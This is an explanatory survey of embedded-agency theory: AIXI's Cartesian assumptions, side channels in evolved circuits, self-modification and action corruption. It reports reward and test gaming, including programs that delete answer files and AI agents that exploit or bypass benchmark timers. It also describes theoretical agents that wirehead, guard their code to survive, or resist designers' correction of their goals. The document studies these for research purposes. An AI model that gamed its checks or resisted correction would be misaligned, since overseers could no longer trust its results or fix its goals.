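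The heat an agent gives off depends on the calculations it runs. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. One action takes a single prize, for a reward of 1. Another cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but to find it the agent has to reverse a hash, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and very hard to undo. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys all the prizes and the reward is 0.

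Soares argues that no environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game. If one agent has the winning action stored in memory and another finds it by a long search, both send the same action after the same history, so a Cartesian environment must give them the same reward. But in the game, the first agent gets 10 and the second may get 0. Whether an agent can win depends on its hardware as well as its policy.

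Wyeth doesn't think this is a good example, and replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn their effects on the world as it learns any other effects. Suppose the search takes up to 2⁴⁰ guesses, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion guesses per second, it takes up to about 18 minutes but sets off the thermometer. At half that speed, it takes up to about 37 minutes and the hardware stays cool. A designer could give the agent actions for running the search at full speed, at half speed or not at all. The heat would be an ordinary consequence of an action, and an agent with enough experience would choose half speed.

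If the agent has no control over its computing, Wyeth considers the game unfair, since even an agent that predicts the heat can't prevent it. (In a harder version that Wyeth suggests, the heat makes the hardware carry out actions that the agent didn't choose.)

The reply works by moving the search to the environment's side of the boundary. The program that decides whether to run the search stays on the agent's side, and it gives off heat too, though the heat hardly matters if the program is small. But AIXI and AIXItl have no separate search to slow down, because both finish all their computing before they send an action. Wyeth accepts that the details depend on where the boundary goes, and no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computing power.

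The agent also needs experience of similar situations. If the first box it meets destroys its prizes, the agent learns about the thermometer too late for that box. Engineers could warn the agent about heat in advance or let it practise on harmless searches.

Soares's objection to the universal intelligence score is harder to answer. The score compares policies by running them all in the same environments. Once the designer treats the processor as part of the environment, a machine with a better fan is in a different environment, even if it faces the same box. Wyeth's reply shows how one agent could learn to play the game well, but not how to compare agents with different hardware.

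Bounded optimality comes closer, because it evaluates a program running on a particular machine. But in Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment still responds only to the agent's actions. To represent the thermometer, the model would have to let the machine's heat affect the environment.

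## What happens when effects bypass the designed inputs and outputs?

The thermometer in the Heating Up game is imaginary, but real circuits have also depended on side channels that their designers never planned for. A side channel is a physical influence between an agent and its environment that the designed interface does not include. Two well-known examples come from experiments by University of Sussex researchers, in which a computer tested thousands of circuits and bred new ones from the best.

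### A circuit without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) set out to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. If we treat the circuit as an agent, the tone is its percept and the output voltage is its action.

The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10-by-10 patch of cells in one corner. Each cell could apply a simple logical function to signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits set the patch's functions and connections. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or with resistors and capacitors, but Thompson provided neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, but they had to distinguish waves that last about 100,000 times as long.

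The search worked as follows:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Score the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged. Make 49 new ones by mixing and mutating strings with high scores, changing 2.7 bits in each on average.
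4. Return to step 2.

Thompson ran the experiment for about 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests of five seconds each, which took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays voltages over time, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

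To find out which cells mattered, Thompson forced cells to give a constant output and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, but the circuit did worse without them. Fixing the output of one such cell severely disrupted the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used that output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

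Engineers who later probed the circuit found no activity during the high part of each wave, but within 200 nanoseconds of that part ending, the output correctly reflected how long it had lasted. They guessed that a little charge was building up or draining away somewhere on the chip, but they couldn't be sure.

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31 °C. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. Moving the best design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, although another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there. The best design also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

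### The circuit that became a radio

Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave of its own, without using any capacitors. The search could connect ten transistors in any pattern through a board of programmable switches, as Bird and Layzell explained in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation could not have guided the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. He guarded against one side channel from the start by giving no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below, so that a circuit couldn't benefit from picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

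Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But when the researchers examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, they found that some with high scores did not oscillate stably and produced weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

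A radio needs an aerial, but nobody had supplied one, so the circuits used the metal tracks on the printed circuit board, which were connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. A test supported this explanation. When someone held a hand near many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose, and it fell again if the person was earthed.

In earlier experiments, some other circuits used the oscilloscope that was meant to observe them as a path to 0 volts, and they stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the oscillators needed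 some initial electrical charge.

### How a search finds a side channel

An evolutionary search scores the behaviour of the physical circuit without access to the designer's diagram. Suppose a circuit earns 0.70 through its intended wiring. A mutation reduces this to 0.68 but also lets the circuit pick up a useful signal from a neighbouring cell, which adds 0.05. The total is now 0.73, so the search favours the mutation without recording where the extra 0.05 came from.

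For this to happen, the mutation only has to occur by chance and raise the score. The search needs no plan, and the circuit needs no model of itself or the room. The same process can make a circuit depend on a fault. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jason Lohn of NASA sometimes found that a faulty wire had been powering an experiment, and that repairing it often ruined the most promising circuits.

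Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers have to decide in advance which influences a simulated circuit can respond to. When they simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions failed to oscillate.

### Information, effects and changes to the computation

Side channels can break the Cartesian model in different ways:

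| What the side channel does | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brings information in | A circuit picks up radio waves from a computer | The agent's actions depend only on its history |
| Carries effects out | A robot's processor gives off radio noise that disturbs another machine | The environment responds only to the agent's actions |
| Changes the computation | Heat alters the delays inside a chip | The policy stays the same |

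A designer can sometimes restore the boundary by redefining the interface, for example by including the radio signal in the circuit's percepts or the robot's radio noise in its actions. The circuit's output is then again a response to its percepts, and the robot's environment again responds to its actions. An exact boundary, like that of an automaton in the Game of Life, would require every outside influence on the agent's interior to count as an input, but a designer can only account for the influences they know about.

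Heat is harder to classify. The chip's temperature changes how the transistors process every signal, rather than being a signal that a fixed program processes, so it is more natural to say that the policy has changed. A designer could still treat the temperature as a percept, because it affects the output.

One physical connection can also have several effects. The oscilloscope received the circuit's output, as intended, but it also completed the circuit and so changed what the circuit computed.

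### Deleted files and sleeping programs

Search algorithms have found similar shortcuts for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Several of these accounts concern GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by mutating them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests.

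In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files, which raised the other programs' scores too, because the scoring program gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The program's only intended output was its answer, but it could also change the disk that held the test, which is an outgoing side channel.

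Many other shortcuts need no side channel. When GenProg had to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. When another project limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In a 1997 simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, an evolved controller applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes became zero, which the simulator recorded as a perfectly gentle landing.

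An agent behind a perfect Cartesian boundary could find these shortcuts too, because each is a permitted action that gets a high score. To prevent them, the designer has to change the score or correct the simulator. But the designer could have protected the deleted files by running the programs without access to the disk.

### When the timer is within reach

Modern systems trained to write fast programs have also exploited flaws in how speed is measured. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to speed up programs for graphics processors, with measured speed as the reward. In the first version, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited a timer that failed to count some of their work, which made the overall speedup appear to be 18-fold. The researchers then changed the timer to stop only after all the work had finished.

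*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of programming, found that AI agents still bypassed timers and exploited how the test repeated its measurements. The benchmark now checks for work the timer might miss and verifies that nothing has replaced the timing functions.

Reinforcement learning places the reward computation outside the agent, but here the timer and the generated program ran on the same machine, so their separation depended entirely on the software that enforced it.

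A mathematical search can exploit a weak test without tampering with the equipment. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, did this when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program checked it only at separate points. For example, if a function must never be negative and the checker tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from inexpensive language models that helped with the scoring. As with the empty list, the remedy is a better test.

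### What can engineers test?

Engineers usually prevent side channels in electronics by restricting the design. They divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts interact, and use a clock so that voltages settle before the next step begins. Small variations in heat or timing then don't affect the result. Thompson deliberately removed these restrictions, and his circuit probably needed less silicon than a conventional design as a result. Bird and Layzell describe the same trade-off, in which constraints make circuits easier to understand but rule out discoveries like the radio.

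Another approach is to vary the conditions during the search. Thompson planned to test every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A design that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the others. In a later experiment, evolution continued on five chips under varied conditions, and some robustness emerged in four out of five cases.

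Tests on other devices are still necessary. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) repeated this type of experiment on modern chips in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. They first loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of about 6%. But an oscillator evolved on one chip gave no measurable output on two others and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. Normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled.

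A circuit design that works on one device or in one set of conditions but fails in another must depend on something that differs between them, though the failure doesn't identify what. Passing is weaker evidence that a design has no such dependence. A design that fails on one chip in five will still pass on ten randomly chosen chips with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten chips are in the same room, a circuit that relies on radio waves from a computer there may pass on every one. Detecting that dependence requires switching off the computer or shielding the circuit. A circuit that still works when shielded from radio waves may depend on disturbances that arrive through the power supply.

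Tests can also become unreliable when the search selects for passing them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that were faster than their parents. Copying speeds stayed constant at first but then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

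Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

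## What happens when the agent can be rewritten, destroyed or copied?

AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the policy. New code breaks this assumption, whether a technician installs it or a robot with access to a keyboard installs it on itself. Heat can also accidentally change what a chip computes.

### Agents that can edit their own code

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets agents modelled on AIXI modify their own programs, which the environment can read but not change. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit to test whether such an agent would ever harm itself. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than anything else would bring, but only by turning itself into something that can take no action except a default one. An agent that maximises utility accepts, since this is its best option.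 If it is wrong about the offer, it gets very little reward and can no longer do anything about it.

In a companion paper, the environment can also change the code. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, store the agent's program in the environment, and one turn works like this:

1. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the program on the history.
2. The program outputs an ordinary action, a proposed text for its own next version, and a setting for a "delusion box". This box sits between the environment and the agent, and can replace observations with whatever the agent specifies.
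3. The environment returns an observation and the program that will run next, which may not be the one the agent proposed.

Ring and Orseau compare four types of agent, first with only the delusion box and then with code that the environment can rewrite:

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the delusion box | When the environment can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its reward to 1 forever | Guards its code so that the false rewards continue |
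| Goal-seeking | Reaching one goal, the sooner the better | Fakes the observations that count as success | Looks for a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Makes its observations predictable | Needs real information to stay safe, but makes errors when it gets it |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses | Avoids relying on it, because it would learn nothing about the world | Guards its code so that it can go on learning |

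The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to try using it. Suppose honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and the agent assigns probability P to the box existing. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Working honestly is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. Trying to use the box is therefore worth more when P is above 2/3.

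With both the box and rewritable code, this agent can behave exactly like a "survival agent", whose only aim is to keep its original program running. Ring and Orseau show this for a case with two possible programs. The original sets the box to give a reward of 1, while a "simpleton" always sets it to give 0. The total reward is then the number of turns on which the original program runs, so the agent maximises its reward by keeping that program running for as many turns as possible. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they only expect a learning agent to end up doing the same. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs.

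Survival can also conflict with learning. Suppose that whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once a survival agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes safe.

### Which utility function judges the change?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats self-modification as part of the agent's action. At each turn the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which policy will make the next choice. Instead of choosing the next policy directly, it may choose a new utility function, a rule for scoring histories, which changes the policy indirectly. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A Q-learning agent may respond differently to the same state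 after more experience, but it still follows a single rule from histories to actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot's deliveries are worth 0.8 per turn by its present utility function. With a discount rate of 0.9, an endless series of them is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. The robot then discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. If it uses the command, it will finish the current delivery and never make another. What it decides depends on how it evaluates the future:

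| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if its present policy would stay in charge | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for the policy that will really be in charge | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident, for example by taking a route that runs over its own reset switch. Everitt and colleagues note that designers who assume a Cartesian boundary typically build ignorant agents. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. They prove that it makes only harmless modifications, by the following argument:

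1. The initial policy is optimal by the original utility function, and its calculation allows for whichever policy will act later.
2. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to some turn and could now install a policy that would choose badly after a certain percept.
3. The agent gives every percept some probability, so installing this policy lowers its expected utility.
4. The agent could take the same action in the world and keep the original policy. The percepts have the same probabilities either way, so this option is worth more.
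5. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install the bad policy. Whatever policy acts next is also optimal, and the argument repeats at every later turn.

The agent may still install a faster version of its program, or even one that would act badly in situations that never arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function, but the proof required every modification to be a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues remove this condition, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

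The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers less capable agents. Small mistakes could compound, because each new version also chooses its successor. If each version achieves 1% less than the last, measured by the original utility function, then after 100 rewrites the agent achieves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what the first version did.

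Keeping the original goal is also a problem if the designers got it wrong, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may remove its own exploration routine if exploring lowers its expected utility. The proof covers only changes to the agent, so a chess program that would never rewrite its utility function might still tamper with the software that reports who won.

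### When the output reaches the source code

The definition of AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, doesn't specify where its output goes. In the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares considers two ways of installing it in a robot. The first connects the output to the motors, so AIXItl cannot change its own program.

This is a disadvantage when other agents can read the program. Suppose a second robot offers ten parcels, but only to a machine whose code guarantees it will give one back tomorrow. AIXItl would keep all ten, because it will choose whatever looks best tomorrow, when it already has the parcels. The second robot can work this out, so it offers nothing. A robot that could replace its program with one that returns a parcel would gain nine parcels.

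Soares's other arrangement connects the output to the memory that holds the program. AIXItl evaluates each output as if it will still be there to choose the next one, but here the first output overwrites it. One commenter on the post agrees that the machine would no longer be AIXItl and would probably "brick" itself, or stop working altogether.

The commenter suggests fixing this by keeping a backup of AIXItl that no new program can reach directly, using a programming language in which every program eventually halts, and ending each program with an instruction to reload the backup. AIXItl then receives the robot's configuration as a percept and sends a new configuration as an action, so it has a working interface again. But reloading the backup also undoes any promise, so if the second robot can read the backup, it will still refuse to hand over the parcels.

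### Missing probability as death

AIXI's hypotheses can represent the agent's destruction without a percept for it, because the probabilities of the next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies on that turn:

L = 1 − Σ(e) ν(e | ha)

Suppose a robot's latest action is to cross a forklift lane. Given its history so far, it finds a parcel with probability 0.6 and no parcel with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it dies, which means that no percept arrives. A policy gives an action only after a percept, so the agent-environment loop stops.

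Martin and colleagues prove that a future that stops is equivalent to a "death state" with a reward of 0 on every later turn, since neither adds anything to the agent's expected reward. AIXI therefore treats death as worth 0, although no designer chose that value.

Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Take a robot that knows its environment and gets the same reward on every turn, with a discount rate of 0.9:

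| Reward range | Reward per turn | Value of living on | Value of dying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.2 | −2 | 0 |

The second row subtracts 1 from each reward. In general, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes any action that brings certain death.

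In most of reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because it lowers the value of each by the same amount (10 at this discount rate). But a policy that ends immediately has no later rewards to lower. If the designer had included death as an explicit state and lowered its reward to −1 too, dying would have a value of −10, and the robot would keep working. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, because death still has a value of 0.

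Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and it can learn that an action is deadly only from indirect evidence, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts with equal weight on two hypotheses about the forklift lane. Under the first, each crossing kills the robot with probability 0.1. Under the second, crossings are safe but produce the same percepts in the same proportions. Each crossing that the robot survives multiplies the ratio of the first weight to the second by 0.9. After 20 crossings, the first hypothesis has a weight of about 0.11, and the robot's estimate of the risk per crossing has fallen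 from 5% to about 1.1%.

If the lane is dangerous, the risk is still 10%, and only about 12% of robots would have survived long enough to make this estimate. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death approaches zero along its actual history, whatever the true risk.

They point out that AIXI may still think that other actions would kill it. Suppose AIXI stands safely at the top of a cliff and never jumps. It sees the same percepts whether or not the jump would be fatal, so its weights for the two possibilities don't change. AIXI becomes confident that a risk is harmless only by taking it and surviving.

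This definition covers only deaths that end the percepts. If the environment replaces a robot's program with Ring and Orseau's simpleton, the robot still moves and receives percepts, so by this definition it is alive, although its original policy no longer runs.

### Two agents on one computer

One program can also change another's behaviour by using the resources it needs. Suppose the warehouse runs a route planner and a stock-keeping agent on the same computer. The planner has half a second for each decision. With the processor to itself, it compares 50 routes and picks the best. When the stock-keeper uses four fifths of the processor, the planner can compare only 10. If each route's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of 50 averages 0.98 and the best of 10 averages 0.91.

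The planner has the same code and may have the same history in both cases, yet it can choose different routes. The stock-keeper, a program in the planner's environment, has therefore changed the planner's policy, which is the rule that connects its histories to its actions. The planner's thinking also slows the stock-keeper down, even if the planner sends the same action it would have sent without thinking. The example therefore breaks the assumptions that the policy is fixed, that computing is unlimited, and that the environment responds only to actions.

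Memory causes a similar conflict. If the computer has 8 gigabytes, the planner's map takes up 5 and the stock table grows from 3 to 4, the two no longer fit. The operating system might move part of the map to disk, which is slower, or shut down one of the programs. In Orseau and Ring's theory of space-time embedded intelligence, such limits come from the environment.

Agents may also compete on purpose. Orseau and Ring observe that deliberate changes to an agent's memory generally involve a second agent with its own purposes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent that accounts for its own vulnerability will act to protect itself, even if its designers never intended this. For example, the planner might learn to start long calculations early so that the stock-keeper can't claim the processor first.

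Engineers can largely restore the separation by giving each program a private region of memory and a fixed share of processor time. The planner then compares about the same number of routes whatever the stock-keeper does. But when one program has nothing to do, its share of processor time goes unused, even if the other program could use it.

### Playing against a copy

Copying leaves the original program intact, but one computation now controls more than one body. Suppose two robots run the same program with the same memory and receive the same percept. Each must cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

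| This robot | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

One way to choose is to hold the copy's move fixed. If q is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is always better, by 1 + q. Both robots reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

The other way is to treat a robot's choice as evidence about what its copy will do. If p is the probability that the two robots make the same move, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies with no source of randomness, p is 1, so both robots cooperate and each gets 3.

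The case for defecting is that neither robot can affect the other's move, and this robot gets more by defecting whatever its copy does. Supporters of this view can accept that cooperative programs end up richer but still deny that cooperating is the better act, because cooperating only gives the robot good news about a move it can't influence. In Jeffrey's smoking example, quitting is likewise good news about a gene but doesn't change it.

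The argument for cooperating is that the comparison includes outcomes that can't occur. Identical programs with identical inputs make the same move, so the only possible payoffs are 3 and 1, not 5 or 0. The smoking example is also different because the gene is a separate cause of both the choice and the cancer, whereas here the same calculation produces both the robot's move and its copy's.

The two sides can agree about what a designer should do. Suppose the designer writes one program for both robots, and each robot cooperates with probability c, using its own random numbers. The average payoff is

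3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c²

This increases with c, from 1 at c = 0 to 3 at c = 1, so the designer should make both robots cooperate. The disagreement is over whether the program, once running, should treat its choice as setting one move or both. A Cartesian agent has a single output channel, so its model treats the copy's move as part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent is decoupled from its environment, which lets a universal agent exploit its similarity to others.

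A designer could try to keep the Cartesian model by describing the copy as a machine that receives this robot's action and repeats it. This model gives the right payoffs when both programs run normally, but it can fail when someone overrides one of them. If the program would cooperate but a technician forces this robot to defect, the model predicts that the copy will defect too. The real copy would still cooperate, because its move depends on the program and not on this robot's action.

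## Can faults in the agent be treated as part of the environment?

In an action corruption, a robot's program chooses one action but the robot carries out another, perhaps because a technician overrides the program or radiation flips a bit in its processor. The simplest way to handle this in the Cartesian model is to keep the boundary and treat the fault as part of the environment. The program's choice then always crosses the boundary unchanged, and anything that alters it afterwards is an effect of the environment, like a wheel slipping on a wet floor.

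### The robot in the radioactive room

Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where some rooms are radioactive enough to make it misbehave. Suppose one room contains a leaking valve. The robot gets a reward of 10 for closing the valve, −30 for opening it further and 0 for staying outside. Inside the room, radiation swaps the commands "close" and "open" with probability q. A robot that enters and commands "close" gets an average of

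10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

This is worth doing if q is below 0.25. If q is above 0.75, the robot should enter and command "open", because the radiation will usually turn this into "close". In between, it should stay outside.

Standard AIXI never learns to treat its own faults as part of the environment, because it treats the actions in its history as its own, no matter what caused them. It is like someone who takes over a video game from a friend who was playing badly, and who doesn't see the friend's mistakes as a sign that the controller is faulty.

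If the program commands "close" but the robot opens the valve, the history records that the robot opened it and got −30. AIXI would expect that result from opening the valve in a room where closing it earns 10. At q = 0.4 the robot therefore keeps going back, expecting 10 each time and getting −6 on average.

### Recomputing the past

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether AIXI would destroy its own hardware. They eventually realised they had different ideas of what AIXI does after a history containing an action it would not have chosen. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward doesn't settle this, because a policy's expected reward is calculated only over histories in which every action follows that policy.

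The version they developed, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, works as follows:

1. Keep the recorded percepts but ignore the recorded actions.
2. Work out which action AIXI would have chosen on the first turn.
3. Add the first recorded percept, work out AIXI's next choice, and continue in this way up to the present.
4. Choose the best next action given this reconstructed history.

After three visits to the valve, the two versions might have these histories:

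| Percept | Action in standard AIXI's history | Action in hardened AIXI's history |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closed, reward 10 | Close | Close |
| Valve open, reward −30 | Open | Close |
| Valve closed, reward 10 | Close | Close |

In the right-hand column, the same choice has had two different results. Hardened AIXI therefore gives more weight to environments where "close" sometimes fails in this room, and it stops entering once it expects a loss from doing so. The method requires AIXI to break ties between equally good actions in a fixed way, so that it always reconstructs the same choices. By turn t, approximating the agent takes roughly t times as long.

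*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar check for another purpose. In its environments, the rewards can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The paper's "reality check" makes an agent verify that it would have taken every action in its history. If it wouldn't have taken one of them, it repeats a single fixed action from then on. A deterministic agent's real history always passes this check in these environments because nothing corrupts its actions. In the radioactive room, one swapped command would make the robot repeat the fixed action permanently.

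### Moving the fault across the boundary

Let f(a′ | a) be the probability that the robot carries out action a′ when its program chooses a. (This probability may also depend on earlier events.) Let μ be the original environment, and let μ′ be a new environment that receives the program's choice, applies f to it and passes the result to μ. The theorem about hardened AIXI is that

value of hardened AIXI in μ, with its actions corrupted by f = value of uncorrupted AIXI in μ′

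To see why, first consider a single turn. If the program chooses a, the probability of percept e is

Σ(a′) f(a′ | a) · μ(e | a′)

This is the same whether f is the last stage of the agent or the first stage of the environment.

The last step is to show that the two agents make the same choices. Uncorrupted AIXI bases its choice on the percepts and its own past choices. Hardened AIXI has the same percepts and reconstructs the same past choices, so it chooses the same action. Each sequence of percepts therefore has the same probability in both cases, and so does each sequence of rewards. The proof fails for standard AIXI because the corrupted actions in its history can affect its later choices.

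The theorem guarantees only that the corrupted agent does as well as AIXI would in μ′. If AIXI would stop exploring too soon there, hardened AIXI will too. AIXI's usual learning guarantees also require μ′ to be in its hypothesis class, so a program must be able to compute the corruption.

A further result assumes that the percepts show which action the robot carried out. Without that information, the robot could still learn that commanding "close" in this room is a bad idea, but it couldn't distinguish a swapped command from a broken valve. If it sees its own arm turning the valve the wrong way, it can link the fault to radiation and expect other commands to go wrong in other radioactive rooms.

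### Learning from harmless tampering

Engineers could give the agent this experience safely by interfering with its hardware in small, reversible ways. The agent would learn which kinds of interference disturb its actions. The simplest physical laws that explain these disturbances should also predict that a falling anvil would disturb its actions permanently, possibly with a reward of 0 from then on. Hardened AIXI would then avoid the anvil, even though none of its hypotheses represents the hardware as computing its choices. An earlier dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*, discusses training standard AIXI with "just-barely-safe hardware modifications" and punishments, but argues that this would teach it only about dangers the programmers notice.

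This part of the argument for hardened AIXI is informal. Physics determines what the robot does even when nobody is tampering with it, so the agent might conclude that its choices never matter. The reply is that AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, but the agent can compute them exactly. Hypotheses that treat the choices as inputs should therefore predict better normally, and hypotheses about tampering should predict better during tampering.

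For this to work, the agent has to combine different predictors for different periods. Chiang and Wyeth, in *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior*, argue that the ordinary universal prior can do this only weakly. Their bound for that prior covers a sequence of independent predictors, each for its own stretch of time, but not predictors that also use what happened in earlier stretches. The agent would need predictors of the second kind to carry its knowledge of the world from normal periods into periods of tampering.

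### Which learning algorithms notice a fault?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the same problem for practical learning algorithms. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one rule to an ordinary Markov decision process:

P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. Kenton and colleagues later clarified that the agent sees the state before it decides, but not the result of the modification.

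Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms that normally aim for the same optimal policy. They differ in how they judge the future:

- Q-learning assumes that the agent will carry out the best action in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will carry out whatever its policy selects there.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent really carried out there.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

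The first three learn the value of each action from the times when the agent carried it out, even if the policy had selected something else. In the valve room, the four algorithms would learn these policies, with the average rewards in brackets:

| Algorithm | q = 0.4 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Enter and command "close" (−6) | Enter and command "close" (−26) |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stay outside (0) | Stay outside (0) |
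| Evolution strategies | Stay outside (0) | Enter and command "open" (6) |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa make the same mistake as standard AIXI. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future modifications, so it predicts the swaps before it enters. If it were already inside, however, it would still command "close", because it ignores the modification affecting its present action.

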